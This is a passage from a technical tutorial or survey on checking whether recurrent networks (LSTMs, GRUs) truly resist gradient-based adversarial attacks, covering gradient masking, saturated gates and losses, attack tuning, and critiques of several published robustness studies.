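Gate behavior also varies in the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) found several units in a small GRU whose reset gates were closed much of the time. A closed reset gate keeps the unit's previous value out of the new candidate value, though the unit may still carry the previous value forward through its update gate. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*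 (2019) found clear differences in gate use between GRUs trained in two different ways. An evaluator therefore can't infer saturation from the architecture and has to measure it in each layer of the model under test.

The task also affects saturation. Gu and colleagues trained several versions of the LSTM to copy ten symbols after a delay of about 500 steps. The standard version never learned high enough forget-gate values and made no progress. The versions that solved the task had forget-gate values close to 1. An LSTM that succeeds on a long-memory task is therefore more likely to have saturated forget gates than one that needs only the last few steps.

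Some training methods saturate gates on purpose. During training, Li and colleagues added random noise to the sum inside each input and forget gate before applying the sigmoid. The noise changes a gate's value most when the gate is near 0.5, so training pushes the sums away from zero, to values where the noise has less effect. In the trained translation model, the forget gates clustered near 0 and 1 and the input gates near 1. Li and colleagues did not add noise to the output gates, because pushing those to the extremes made the model worse.

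The resulting model translated slightly better than the ordinary one, scoring 31.95 against 31.00 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. It was also much less sensitive to changes in its gate weights. When Li and colleagues rounded those weights coarsely and limited their range, the new model lost 0.51 BLEU points, compared with 9.03 for the ordinary one.

That is the robustness in the paper's title, and it concerns changes to the model's weights, not adversarial changes to its input. The method could also make the model more robust to attack by pushing a gate further from its midpoint, so that the attacker needs a larger change to flip it. But this also flattens the gate's slope, which can hide the changes that would still succeed. Either effect could explain a higher score under FGSM or PGD.

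## Checking the gradients before trusting an attack

An evaluator can distinguish between some of these explanations by checking the input gradients before running a stronger attack. The checks need a trained model, a few dozen correctly classified sequences and some extra forward and backward passes. They can expose faulty code and show which parts of a sequence a gradient attack can't use, but they can't show that the model is robust.

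### Plot the gradient at every time step

This check computes the input gradient for each sequence and records two numbers at each time step: the length of the gradient vector and the share of its entries that are exactly zero. Both matter because only exact zeros stop a sign-based attack from moving an input, while tiny entries are enough to stop an L2 attack. The gradient lengths can span dozens of orders of magnitude, so they are best plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the sequences differ in length, they should be aligned at the last step.

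The shape of the plot is a first clue to the cause. A gradient that shrinks by a similar factor at every step produces a straight line. In the earlier tanh example, the factor is about 2.5 per step once the state has settled. If the gradient abruptly becomes exactly zero, always the same number of steps from the end, the more likely cause is code that cuts it off. Zeros at every time step suggest a saturated loss, which multiplies the whole gradient by the same tiny number.

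Checking the gradients of single sequences as well as the average can reveal zeros that the average hides. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one network had a zero gradient for all 500 filled-in ballot marks tested and for none of the 500 empty ones, so an average over both classes would have looked small rather than zero.

### Compare the gradient with finite differences

The slope of the loss along a direction $v$ of length 1 can also come from two forward passes:

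$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \quad\text{should be close to}\quad v^\top \nabla_x L(x)$$

when the step $\eta$ is small. The left side uses no backpropagation, so an error in the gradient code can't affect it. Here are the values for two examples from the discussion of how gradients mislead attacks: the tanh unit whose first input decides the class, and the nearly closed gate. Their budgets are 0.15 and 0.3.

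| | Tanh unit, first input | Nearly closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10⁻⁹ | −0.037 |
| Finite difference, step of 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | −0.036 |
| Finite difference, step equal to the budget | 5.7 | 1.6 |

At the small step the values agree, so backpropagation has computed the right derivative. At a step the size of the budget, they are far apart, and for the gate even the sign differs, so the gradient describes only a small neighbourhood of the input. This is a warning sign of masking but doesn't prove it, because any curved function behaves this way to some extent. The mismatch matters if one of the large steps raises the loss much more than the gradient attack did.

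Disagreement at small steps usually means that the code has a fault or that some operation has no usable derivative. Rounding error can also cause it, and repeating the test in 64-bit arithmetic helps rule that out first. A 32-bit loss near 1 has a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which can produce a slope error of about 0.0003 when the step is 0.0001. The true gradient at an LSTM's early time steps may be far smaller than that.

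*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports a check of this kind with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in ten random directions per image. The mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, which the paper takes as evidence that the gradients are not masked. But a random step of length 0.01 in an image of 150,000 numbers changes each number by only about 0.00003. The check therefore supports the claim that the gradients are correct, but it doesn't show how useful they are to an attacker with a realistic budget.

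For an LSTM, it is better to perturb one time step or one short block of steps at a time, because perturbing the whole sequence in a random direction mostly measures the late steps if those have the largest effect. The FGSM direction is also worth trying.

### Replace the beginning of the sequence

A near-zero gradient at early steps can mean that those inputs no longer affect the model's output, or that they do and the gradient doesn't reflect it. You can tell which by replacing only the first part of a correctly classified sequence with the same stretch of a sequence from another class, then comparing the logits (the raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) for the two versions. The logits can change a lot without changing the predicted label.

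If replacing part of the input with many different alternatives barely changes the logits, the model ignores that part, at least on such data, and the tiny gradient is accurate. If the logits change a lot even though the gradient is near zero, the gradient may be masked. Gong and Poellabauer's speech model is an obvious candidate for this test.

A replacement is usually a much larger change than the budget allows, and the join between the two sequences may itself disturb the model. Joining in a beginning from the same class serves as a control. The evaluator can then shrink the replacement by moving only part of the way from the original $x$ to the spliced sequence $x'$:

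$$x^{(\lambda)} = x + \lambda\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

If the label changes at a $\lambda$ small enough to keep $x^{(\lambda)}$ inside the budget, the evaluator has found an adversarial example without using a gradient. In the tanh example, suppose the replacement changes the first input from 0.1 to −0.2. The class flips just after $\lambda = 1/3$, where the input has changed by 0.1, within the budget of 0.15.

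### Rule out faults in the code

An attacker can compute the wrong gradient in more ways with a recurrent network than with a feedforward one. To save memory, programmers often train on long sequences with truncated backpropagation, which cuts the sequence into windows and stops the gradient at each boundary. If the attack reuses that code, the gradient is zero at every step before the last window, although those inputs still affect the output. Detaching a hidden state, so that the program treats it as a constant, has the same result. In both cases, the finite difference is nonzero where the computed gradient is zero.

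Some programs also carry the hidden state over from one batch to the next. The loss then depends on earlier batches, and an adversarial example may stop working when the evaluator tests it from a fresh state. The evaluator can check for this by running the same sequence twice with other data in between. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, either the hidden state is carrying over or a source of randomness is still on.

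The usual random component is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during training. In the deep-learning framework PyTorch, it is easy to leave dropout on during an attack by mistake. When an LSTM runs on an Nvidia GPU through the cuDNN library, PyTorch raises an error if the evaluator tries to compute gradients in evaluation mode. Switching the model to training mode removes the error but turns dropout back on. The evaluator should disable cuDNN for the attack or set every dropout rate to zero.

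The check should also cover padding, the dummy values that programs add to short sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. If the model reads its final state only after the padding, the real inputs are many steps further from the output and their gradients shrink. This is a fault if the model would stop at the last real step in actual use. The attack must also leave the padding unchanged, or it may fool the model by changing values that aren't part of the real input.

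A text model turns each word into an integer and looks up a vector for it. The loss has no derivative with respect to an integer, so the evaluator has to take gradients with respect to the vectors and then find real words that match the changed vectors. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) made a similar adjustment for a malware detector that reads raw bytes, sampling changes among the looked-up vectors and converting the results back to bytes. Rounding and other stepwise preprocessing also block the gradient. The common fix is to keep the operation in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass.

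Finally, the attack itself may be faulty. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point it reached, even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. Against one image defence, this discarded successful attacks on 33% of the inputs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts. An evaluator should therefore try the chosen implementation on a model known to be weak before using it on the LSTM.

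### Test for a saturated loss

Most classifiers convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, and most attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, let $z_c$ be the logit of the correct class, $z_r$ that of the other class, and $p_r$ the probability of the other class. The gradient at time step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = p_r\,\frac{\partial (z_r - z_c)}{\partial x_t}, \qquad p_r = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_c - z_r}} .$$

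A very confident model has a tiny $p_r$, which shrinks the gradient by the same factor at every time step. A plot of the gradient's size over time can therefore distinguish this effect from the decay caused by recurrence.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes an image for which a network gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 made $p_r$ about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for a 32-bit number to hold at full precision. The program recorded it as zero, so the entire input gradient was zero. A similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 still produced a nonzero gradient.

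The computed gradient can be wrong well before it reaches zero. Programs usually calculate the gradient for the correct class's logit as that class's probability minus 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads the other by more than about 17. The gradient then still pushes the other logit up but no longer pushes the correct one down. In the many two-class models that have a single sigmoid output, the whole gradient can be zero once the logit passes about 17, for inputs whose correct class is the one the sigmoid scores near 1.

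Loss saturation and the LSTM's decay also multiply together to shrink the gradient. If saturation has already scaled the gradient by 10⁻¹⁶, a forget gate of 0.5 makes the cell-path gradient round to zero after about 96 steps instead of 150.

The remedy is to attack the logits directly, by raising

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \max_{j \ne c} z_j - z_c .$$

This loss leaves out the softmax, so confidence alone can't shrink its gradient. The ballot study compared it with cross-entropy, using APGD on 500 filled-in and 500 empty marks. These are the robust accuracies of a convolutional network called ResNet-20:

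| L∞ budget | Trained on clear marks: cross-entropy | Trained on clear marks: logits | Trained with ambiguous marks: cross-entropy | Trained with ambiguous marks: logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so 100% accuracy must mean the attack failed. The network trained with ambiguous marks even seems to become more robust as the budget grows. However, in the top row, the network trained on clear marks had a zero gradient on every image, yet the logit attack didn't fool it at 4/255 either. A zero gradient therefore makes an attack result uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model is weak at that budget.

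The study tested a linear classifier, three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, but no recurrent networks. The two losses gave nearly the same results on the linear classifier and one of the transformers. An LSTM classifier that ends in a softmax does the same final calculation as these models, so it can fail in the same way. Whether it does depends on its logit gaps, which take one forward pass to measure.

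Pintor and colleagues saw a similar effect on a digit classifier trained by defensive distillation, a method that pushes the final layer into saturation. The classifier's robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used logits. Logit losses can also fail, however. The version in AutoAttack divides the gap between logits by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits, so it is undefined for two classes, and the ballot study dropped the division. On another defence, the divisor came so close to zero that attacks using this loss left 20% robust accuracy, compared with 2% for cross-entropy. Running both losses and keeping the worse result for each input is safest. Neither loss fixes a gradient that vanishes inside the LSTM.

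### Diagnostics from the literature

Several researchers have tried to turn such checks into scores. Gomes tested five of these scores on image classifiers and found that two tracked masking best. One is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same input, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps. The table also shows the average gradient length and the linearisation error, the relative error of a straight-line estimate of the predicted class's logit.

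| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Gradient length | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples, not masked | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, masked | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 11.3 |
| Clipped weight gradients, masked | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, masked | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Trained normally, no defence | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 4.0 |

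The scores can reveal masking that a gradient-free attack misses. Adversarial Interpolation kept about 73% accuracy under both PGD and SPSA but only 39% under AutoAttack, and it had the lowest similarity score of the published defences tested. The undefended network in the bottom row scores as badly as the masked ones even though PGD fools it every time, so a low score is suspicious only if the model also withstands the attack.

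These scores can miss masking in LSTMs. Gomes treats long gradients as a sign of masking, because the masked image networks had steep, jagged losses. An LSTM with vanishing gradients would have a very short average gradient length and pass. Gomes also warns that the scores depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a reference value from a model known to be robust. Without a robust LSTM, an evaluator can only compare versions of the same model.

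Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, disputes that steady gradients indicate robustness. He trained two small clothing-image classifiers on PGD examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Early in an attack, successive gradients had an average similarity of 0.76 in the first model and 0.20 in the second, yet robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was 8% for the first and 68% for the second. However, he recorded the gradients at a budget of 0.1, where the models' accuracies were nearly equal (73% and 75%), so the comparison mixes two budgets. He also measured robustness only with PGD. A masked model would also show low similarity and high accuracy under PGD, so the experiment can't rule out masking in the second model.

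Changes in a score during training may be more informative than its absolute value. TRADES, a popular method of training image classifiers to resist attack, sometimes produces masked models. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracked the similarity of successive gradients and a measure of how far an attack is from converging. Both jumped in the same training epoch when masking appeared, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely moved. *Auto-ART* used the convergence measure to screen 12 setups with known masking. The measure detected 75% of them alone and 92% (11 of 12) when combined with two other signals. The detection thresholds came from a leaderboard of image classifiers and may not suit other data.

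Pintor and colleagues take a different approach and examine the attack instead of the model. Their six indicators each detect one way in which a gradient attack can fail:

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or the program can't compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input |
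| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the target |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget |

They applied the indicators to seven defences whose original robust accuracies ranged from 32% to 95%. Every defence triggered at least one indicator, and after they fixed the attacks accordingly, no defence's robust accuracy exceeded 9%. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators. These results are strong, but they had picked most of the defences because others had already broken them, and they set the two adjustable thresholds on the same models.

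The unconstrained attack gives less consistent results. It failed on some images for each of six further image models, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that the robustness figures for all six are unreliable. Yet when Gomes ran PGD without a budget on three of the same defences, it fooled them on every image. The failures may therefore come more from the settings of one attack than from the models. A large budget was more informative in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021). PGD with a budget of 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps on a digit classifier trained with heavy noise to protect privacy, but it reached 100% success on a second architecture with the same training settings. An evaluator therefore can't infer masking from the training method alone.

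An LSTM could mask its early steps and still trigger none of the six indicators. Its overall gradient isn't zero, because the late steps contribute to it. The loss is smooth near the input, the attack converges, and an unbounded attack can succeed by overwriting the last few steps. The evaluator should therefore repeat the checks with the attack confined to the early part of the sequence. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) records the direction and length of the gradient at each attack step, which distinguishes a gradient that keeps changing direction from one that only shrinks. Recording both for each block of time steps would show where in the sequence the gradient stops being useful to the attack.

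Some researchers now require a model to pass such checks before they claim robustness. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires that PGD succeed at 20 times the normal budget, that it beat a random change, that SPSA not find a higher loss, and that the loss never fall as the budget grows. All 50 model runs passed, but the study checked only one input in each. It also carried the best attack from each smaller budget over to the larger ones, so the reported loss couldn't fall. Without carrying attacks over, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct runs.

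## Making the gradient attack stronger

A model can pass these checks and still look more robust than it is because the attack was weak. The easiest remedy is to rerun the gradient attack with more steps, a better step size and several starting points, and to repeat it over a range of budgets. This can correct for a poorly tuned attack, but the stronger attack still follows the model's gradients, so it can't correct for gradients that point the wrong way from every starting point.

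### Steps and step size

Under an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ move each input value by at most $K\alpha$. Ten steps of $\varepsilon/100$ therefore use at most a tenth of the budget, and moving a value from one edge of the budget to the other requires $K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$.

Large steps can also weaken the attack by making it overshoot. Raj and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from the unchanged input. That allows plenty of movement, but the change to each input number is always a multiple of $\varepsilon/4$, so it can take only nine values from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. If the loss peaks between two of those values, the attack moves back and forth across the peak without reaching it.

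To choose the number of steps, an evaluator can plot the best loss so far for each sequence, run the attack until the curves flatten, and then check that ten times as many steps don't lower the accuracy. A flat curve only means that this run has stopped improving. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four robust image classifiers, with seven step sizes from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/100$. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below what their own method reached, so a large step count is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

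Their method, APGD, replaces the fixed step size with rules. Each update mixes the usual PGD move with part of the previous one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z^{k+1} &= \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\big),\\
x^{k+1} &= \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The step size $\alpha_k$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole budget in one step. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and that check didn't change the step size. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far and searches around it with the smaller step. The user sets only the number of steps.

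APGD mainly helps by preventing bad step-size settings, so the gain is modest if the fixed step was already sensible. Across 43 image classifiers attacked through the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under APGD.

APGD did worse than the best fixed step on 11 of the 43. Croce and Hein report that this happened mainly on models with masked gradients, where a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. In plain PGD, a step that large moves every number to one edge of its range, so the attack jumps between distant corners of the budget instead of refining one point. When an evaluator suspects masking, one extra run with that step size is worthwhile.

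### Starting points

More steps won't fix an attack that starts in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example of a nearly closed gate. Starting from a random point worked 45% of the time in that example, but that figure is for a gate that depends on a single number.

Real gates add up many inputs, which makes random starts less effective. Suppose 40 inputs with weights of 1 replace the single input with a weight of 40. Random changes to the 40 inputs mostly cancel out, so the chance of starting on the useful side falls from 45% to about 11%. Starting from a random corner, with every input moved up or down by the full budget, raises that chance to 21%. Moving all 40 inputs the same way by one random amount restores it to 45%. So for time series, it makes sense to include some starts that shift one measurement in the same direction over a whole block of time steps.

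If each start succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs roughly $3/p$ starts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 11%, that is about 25 starts. If five independent gates of this kind must open together, the attacker needs about 150,000 starts, which no evaluator will run. If 20 starts all fail on an input, the success rate per start could still be as high as 14%.

### Stepping within an L2 budget

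The robustness claim determines the norm, but the evaluator can choose how the attack steps within it. An ordinary L2 attack can leave the early time steps almost unchanged. Rescaling the gradient to the same length at every time step spreads the change evenly, but the change at each time step may then be too small to alter the class. In the earlier example of a tanh unit whose first input decides the class, an even spread over all 31 inputs changes the first one by only 0.027, and the class stays the same.

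An attack that changes only the first input can change it by the full 0.15, and it succeeds. The evaluator should therefore also attack one block of time steps at a time, rescaling the gradient within the block so that its tiny size doesn't matter. This works as long as the gradient points in the right direction and hasn't rounded to zero.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an input if any of them succeeds. The first is APGD on the cross-entropy loss. The second is APGD on a loss built from the logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, also trying nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each run of a gradient attack takes 100 steps, so if every attack fails on an input, the 19 gradient runs total 1,900 steps.

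A varied set of attacks can do about as well as many restarts of a single attack. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, AutoAttack lowered the published score of every model but one. The original evaluation of that model used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. It found a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack.

An evaluator has to adapt AutoAttack before using it on an LSTM. Croce and Hein define valid inputs as numbers between 0 and 1, which suits images. Standardised measurements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they often fall outside that range, and clipping them would corrupt the input. The targeted logit loss also uses the four highest logits, so it needs at least four classes. Croce and Hein tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show that 100 steps are enough for a network unrolled over a long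 sequence.

### The curve over ε

Running the same attack at many budgets gives a curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$, and parts of its shape are known in advance. At $\varepsilon = 0$, it must equal the accuracy with no attack. The true robust accuracy never rises with $\varepsilon$, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With an unlimited budget, it must reach zero unless the model gives every possible input the same label, because the attacker can replace any input with one that the model assigns to a different class. This is lower than the accuracy of random guessing because the attacker deliberately causes wrong answers.

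If the measured curve rises or levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist. PGD is better for this check than FGSM, which tries only one point at each budget. At a large budget, that point may lie far outside the region where the gradient is accurate, so the FGSM curve can rise even on a model with useful gradients.

The sweep has to include large budgets. Both 2026 studies of intrusion detection use standardised features and stop at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of a standard deviation. Raj and colleagues describe a budget of 0.01 as 1% of the feature range, but standardised features have no fixed range, so 0.01 is 1% of a standard deviation. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their LSTM still classified about 30% of inputs correctly under PGD. A sweep up to several standard deviations would have shown whether the attack could reduce that accuracy to zero.

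Because an unlimited attack can overwrite the last few time steps, the evaluator should also run the sweep on the early steps alone. Accuracy needn't fall to zero in this sweep, since the early steps may no longer affect the model's output. The replacement test described earlier provides a minimum success rate for the attack. If swapping in the beginnings of other sequences changes the label of 30% of sequences, an unlimited attack on the same steps should fool the model on at least those 30%.

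### A lead that disappears under PGD

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, compared an LSTM with a GRU on network traffic. Each input is a window of five consecutive traffic records, grouped by source and destination address. The label is the class of the last record, which is either normal traffic or one of nine kinds of attack. Each model had a single recurrent layer of 64 units, and both were about 96% accurate on unaltered traffic. The table shows their accuracy under adversarial attack. Where the paper's text and results table disagree, the cell gives the figure from the text first, then the one from the results table.

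| Attack | ε | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 89.83% | 89.78% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 80.45% / 73.72% | 77.78% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 75.75% / 66.11% | 71.15% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 60.45% | 51.65% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 67.84% / 63.65% | 65.83% / 74.83% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 32.77% | 35.20% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the LSTM leads the GRU by 8.8 percentage points under FGSM and trails it by 2.4 under PGD. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the LSTM leads under both attacks according to the text, but the GRU leads under both according to the table. Either way, the order is the same under FGSM and PGD.

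The LSTM's lead at 0.1 was therefore not real robustness. Within the same budget, PGD succeeded on at least 27.7% of the LSTM's windows where FGSM had failed, compared with at least 16.5% for the GRU. FGSM, which takes only one step, overstated both models' robustness, especially the LSTM's. But PGD found those examples using the LSTM's own gradients, so the gradients were useful to an attacker who recomputed them at each step. This masking is much milder than the kind that defeats every gradient attack.

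It's still unclear whether the GRU is the more robust of the two. The result comes from one trained model of each kind, tested on a subset of unstated size. Maseno and colleagues also don't give PGD's step count, step size or number of restarts, so both scores could fall a lot further. They generated the attacks with ART, one of the four libraries in which Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned its last point instead of its best. If the version Maseno and colleagues used had that fault, the PGD scores are too high. They say they didn't test attacks carried over from other models or stronger optimisation-based attacks.

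Gradients vanishing over time are an unlikely cause of the FGSM result. Only four recurrent steps separate the first record from the last. Even with forget gates at 0.5, the cell path passes back $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the gradient, and FGSM and L∞ PGD use only its sign. Each step would have to shrink the gradient by a factor of more than ten billion for it to round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The label belongs to the last record, whose gradient doesn't pass through any of these steps. A saturated gate, an overconfident softmax or an ordinary curved loss is a more plausible cause, but the reported scores aren't enough to distinguish them.

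The LSTM's higher FGSM score probably comes mostly from recognising more normal traffic, which is the majority class, rather than from catching more intruders. On the full test set at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the LSTM recognised 85% of normal traffic and the GRU recognised 71%. Both models recognised 1% or less of the backdoor and injection attacks, so they were about equally bad at detecting the traffic that an intruder wants to pass off as normal.

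### An LSTM without recurrence

Raj and colleagues' experiment helps to show how much of such a drop is due to recurrence, because their LSTM received all 30 traffic features as a single time step and so had no recurrence. With one step and the usual starting state of zero, the forget gate and the recurrent weights only multiply zeros, so neither has any effect. The forget gate therefore can't filter out small perturbations here, as they suggest it might. Their "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers and has no convolutions, so the experiment compares two feedforward networks, one with gates and one without.

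| Attack | ε | LSTM | "CNN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 85.0% | 95.5% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 58.3% | 56.1% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 51.3% | 49.5% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 29.6% | 28.7% |

The "CNN" is well ahead at the smallest budget, and the LSTM is slightly ahead at the other two. The order at each budget is the same under both attacks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the LSTM does 21.7 points worse under PGD than under FGSM, and the "CNN" does 20.8 points worse. A gap of that size can evidently occur without recurrence or gates, which makes the 27.7-point drop in Maseno and colleagues' LSTM less remarkable, though the two studies used different data.

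The PGD attack always started from the clean input to make the evaluation deterministic. Running it again would give the same result, so the scores include no benefit from restarts. For a network whose gates may be saturated, random starts are the first improvement to try.

The study's third model, a random forest, had an accuracy under PGD of 26.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 26.6% at 0.05 and 28.0% at 0.1. Raj and colleagues take the flat curve as a sign of brittle decision boundaries that even the smallest attack had already crossed. But the forest has no gradients, so they made its adversarial examples on the "CNN", and an attack designed for the forest might bring its accuracy much lower. The rise at the end means that the largest attack missed some examples that the 0.05 attack found. Those examples are also within the larger budget, so the forest's robust accuracy at 0.1 can't be above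 26.6%. Its 28.0% is not comparable with the LSTM's 29.6%, which came from a direct attack.

They also report CLEVER scores, which are supposed to estimate the smallest input change that makes a model fail. But their formula computes the average distance between test inputs of the same class. It doesn't use the model, so the scores can't show whether the LSTM is robust or its gradients are masked.

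### A nearly linear response

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) attacked an LSTM that predicts daily river flow from rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation. It compared the LSTM with HBV, a conventional model that tracks water through stores such as snow, soil and groundwater. The attack could change each day's rainfall and potential evaporation by up to 0.2 mm and its temperature by up to 0.2 °C ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), which is within the usual uncertainty of weather data.

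The study scored predictions with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, where 1 is a perfect match with the observed flow. Across 1,347 German river catchments, FGSM lowered the LSTM's median efficiency from 0.833 to 0.728 and HBV's from 0.681 to 0.517. The LSTM also lost less among catchments with similar starting scores. Where the original efficiency was between 0.8 and 0.9, the median loss was 0.075 for the LSTM and 0.117 for HBV.

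The study then raised $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5 and found that the damage grew almost in proportion. For each day of the test period in one catchment, it fitted a straight line to the predicted flow against $\varepsilon$. The LSTM's median $R^2$ was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This matters for masking because FGSM finds the worst possible input change when a model is linear throughout the budget. The paper therefore argues that an iterative attack couldn't do much better. It reports that trying one on several catchments gave very similar results, but it doesn't show those results.

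These fits follow a single line, from the original input towards the FGSM point, so they can't rule out a more harmful change in another direction. The nearly closed gate also looks linear along that line. Its loss rises almost in proportion to the distance moved, even though the attack is moving away from a far more harmful change.

The paper partly addresses this gap by testing 100 random combinations of signs on one catchment, and the response was again close to linear in most cases. But random signs rarely push a gate far. If the gate depends on 40 inputs, as in the restart example, a random combination at the full budget opens it about four times in a million.

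The steepness of the response may be more informative than its linearity. On a linear model with $n$ equally important inputs, FGSM has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a random-sign perturbation of the same size. If the LSTM's gradients are useful, its predictions should therefore change much more along the FGSM direction than along the random ones.

On balance, the gradients of this LSTM look useful. FGSM increased the squared error in every catchment, and the loss includes the flow on every day, so most days' weather affects an output within a step or two. The comparison with HBV may even understate the LSTM's advantage, because FGSM may miss some of HBV's weaknesses. HBV contains thresholds, such as a temperature below which no snow melts, and its gradient is zero on the flat side of each one.

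But the study doesn't show how either model would fare against an attacker who doesn't depend on gradients. Its discussion leaves three things to future work: gradient-free attacks, a proper test of iterative attacks, and larger changes that often cross thresholds.

### An LSTM with an output at every frame

An older attack shows that gradients can be used to make an LSTM fail in very specific ways. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system built around an LSTM. They chose 10 wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and counted an attack as a success only if the system produced the chosen phrase exactly. With up to 5,000 gradient steps, they succeeded on all 1,000 pairs.

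Their attack minimised the size of the change plus a multiple of the loss for the chosen phrase, subject to a limit on the change's loudness. Each time it succeeded, they lowered the limit and continued. On average, the final change's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 2.8% of its amplitude.

A single FGSM step could cause transcription errors, but it could not make DeepSpeech output a phrase the attacker chose. Near the original recording, the FGSM direction lowered the loss faster than the direction of a known adversarial example, but the loss soon levelled off, well before the output reached the chosen phrase. Some attacks took more steps than the usual limit, such as making classical music transcribe as speech, for which Carlini and Wagner ran 20,000. If they had stopped after FGSM, or after the 40 steps common in robustness studies, DeepSpeech might have looked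 resistant to targeted attacks.

A large perturbation budget probably doesn't explain the success. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note that people could easily hear the changes in earlier attacks of this kind. Their own attack made changes that listeners effectively couldn't hear, and it still succeeded every time.

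DeepSpeech's design probably made the attack easier, though. The system splits each second of audio into 50 frames and outputs character probabilities for every frame. The loss, called connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the chosen phrase over the frames:

$$L = -\log \sum_{\pi} \prod_{t} y^{t}_{\pi_t}.$$

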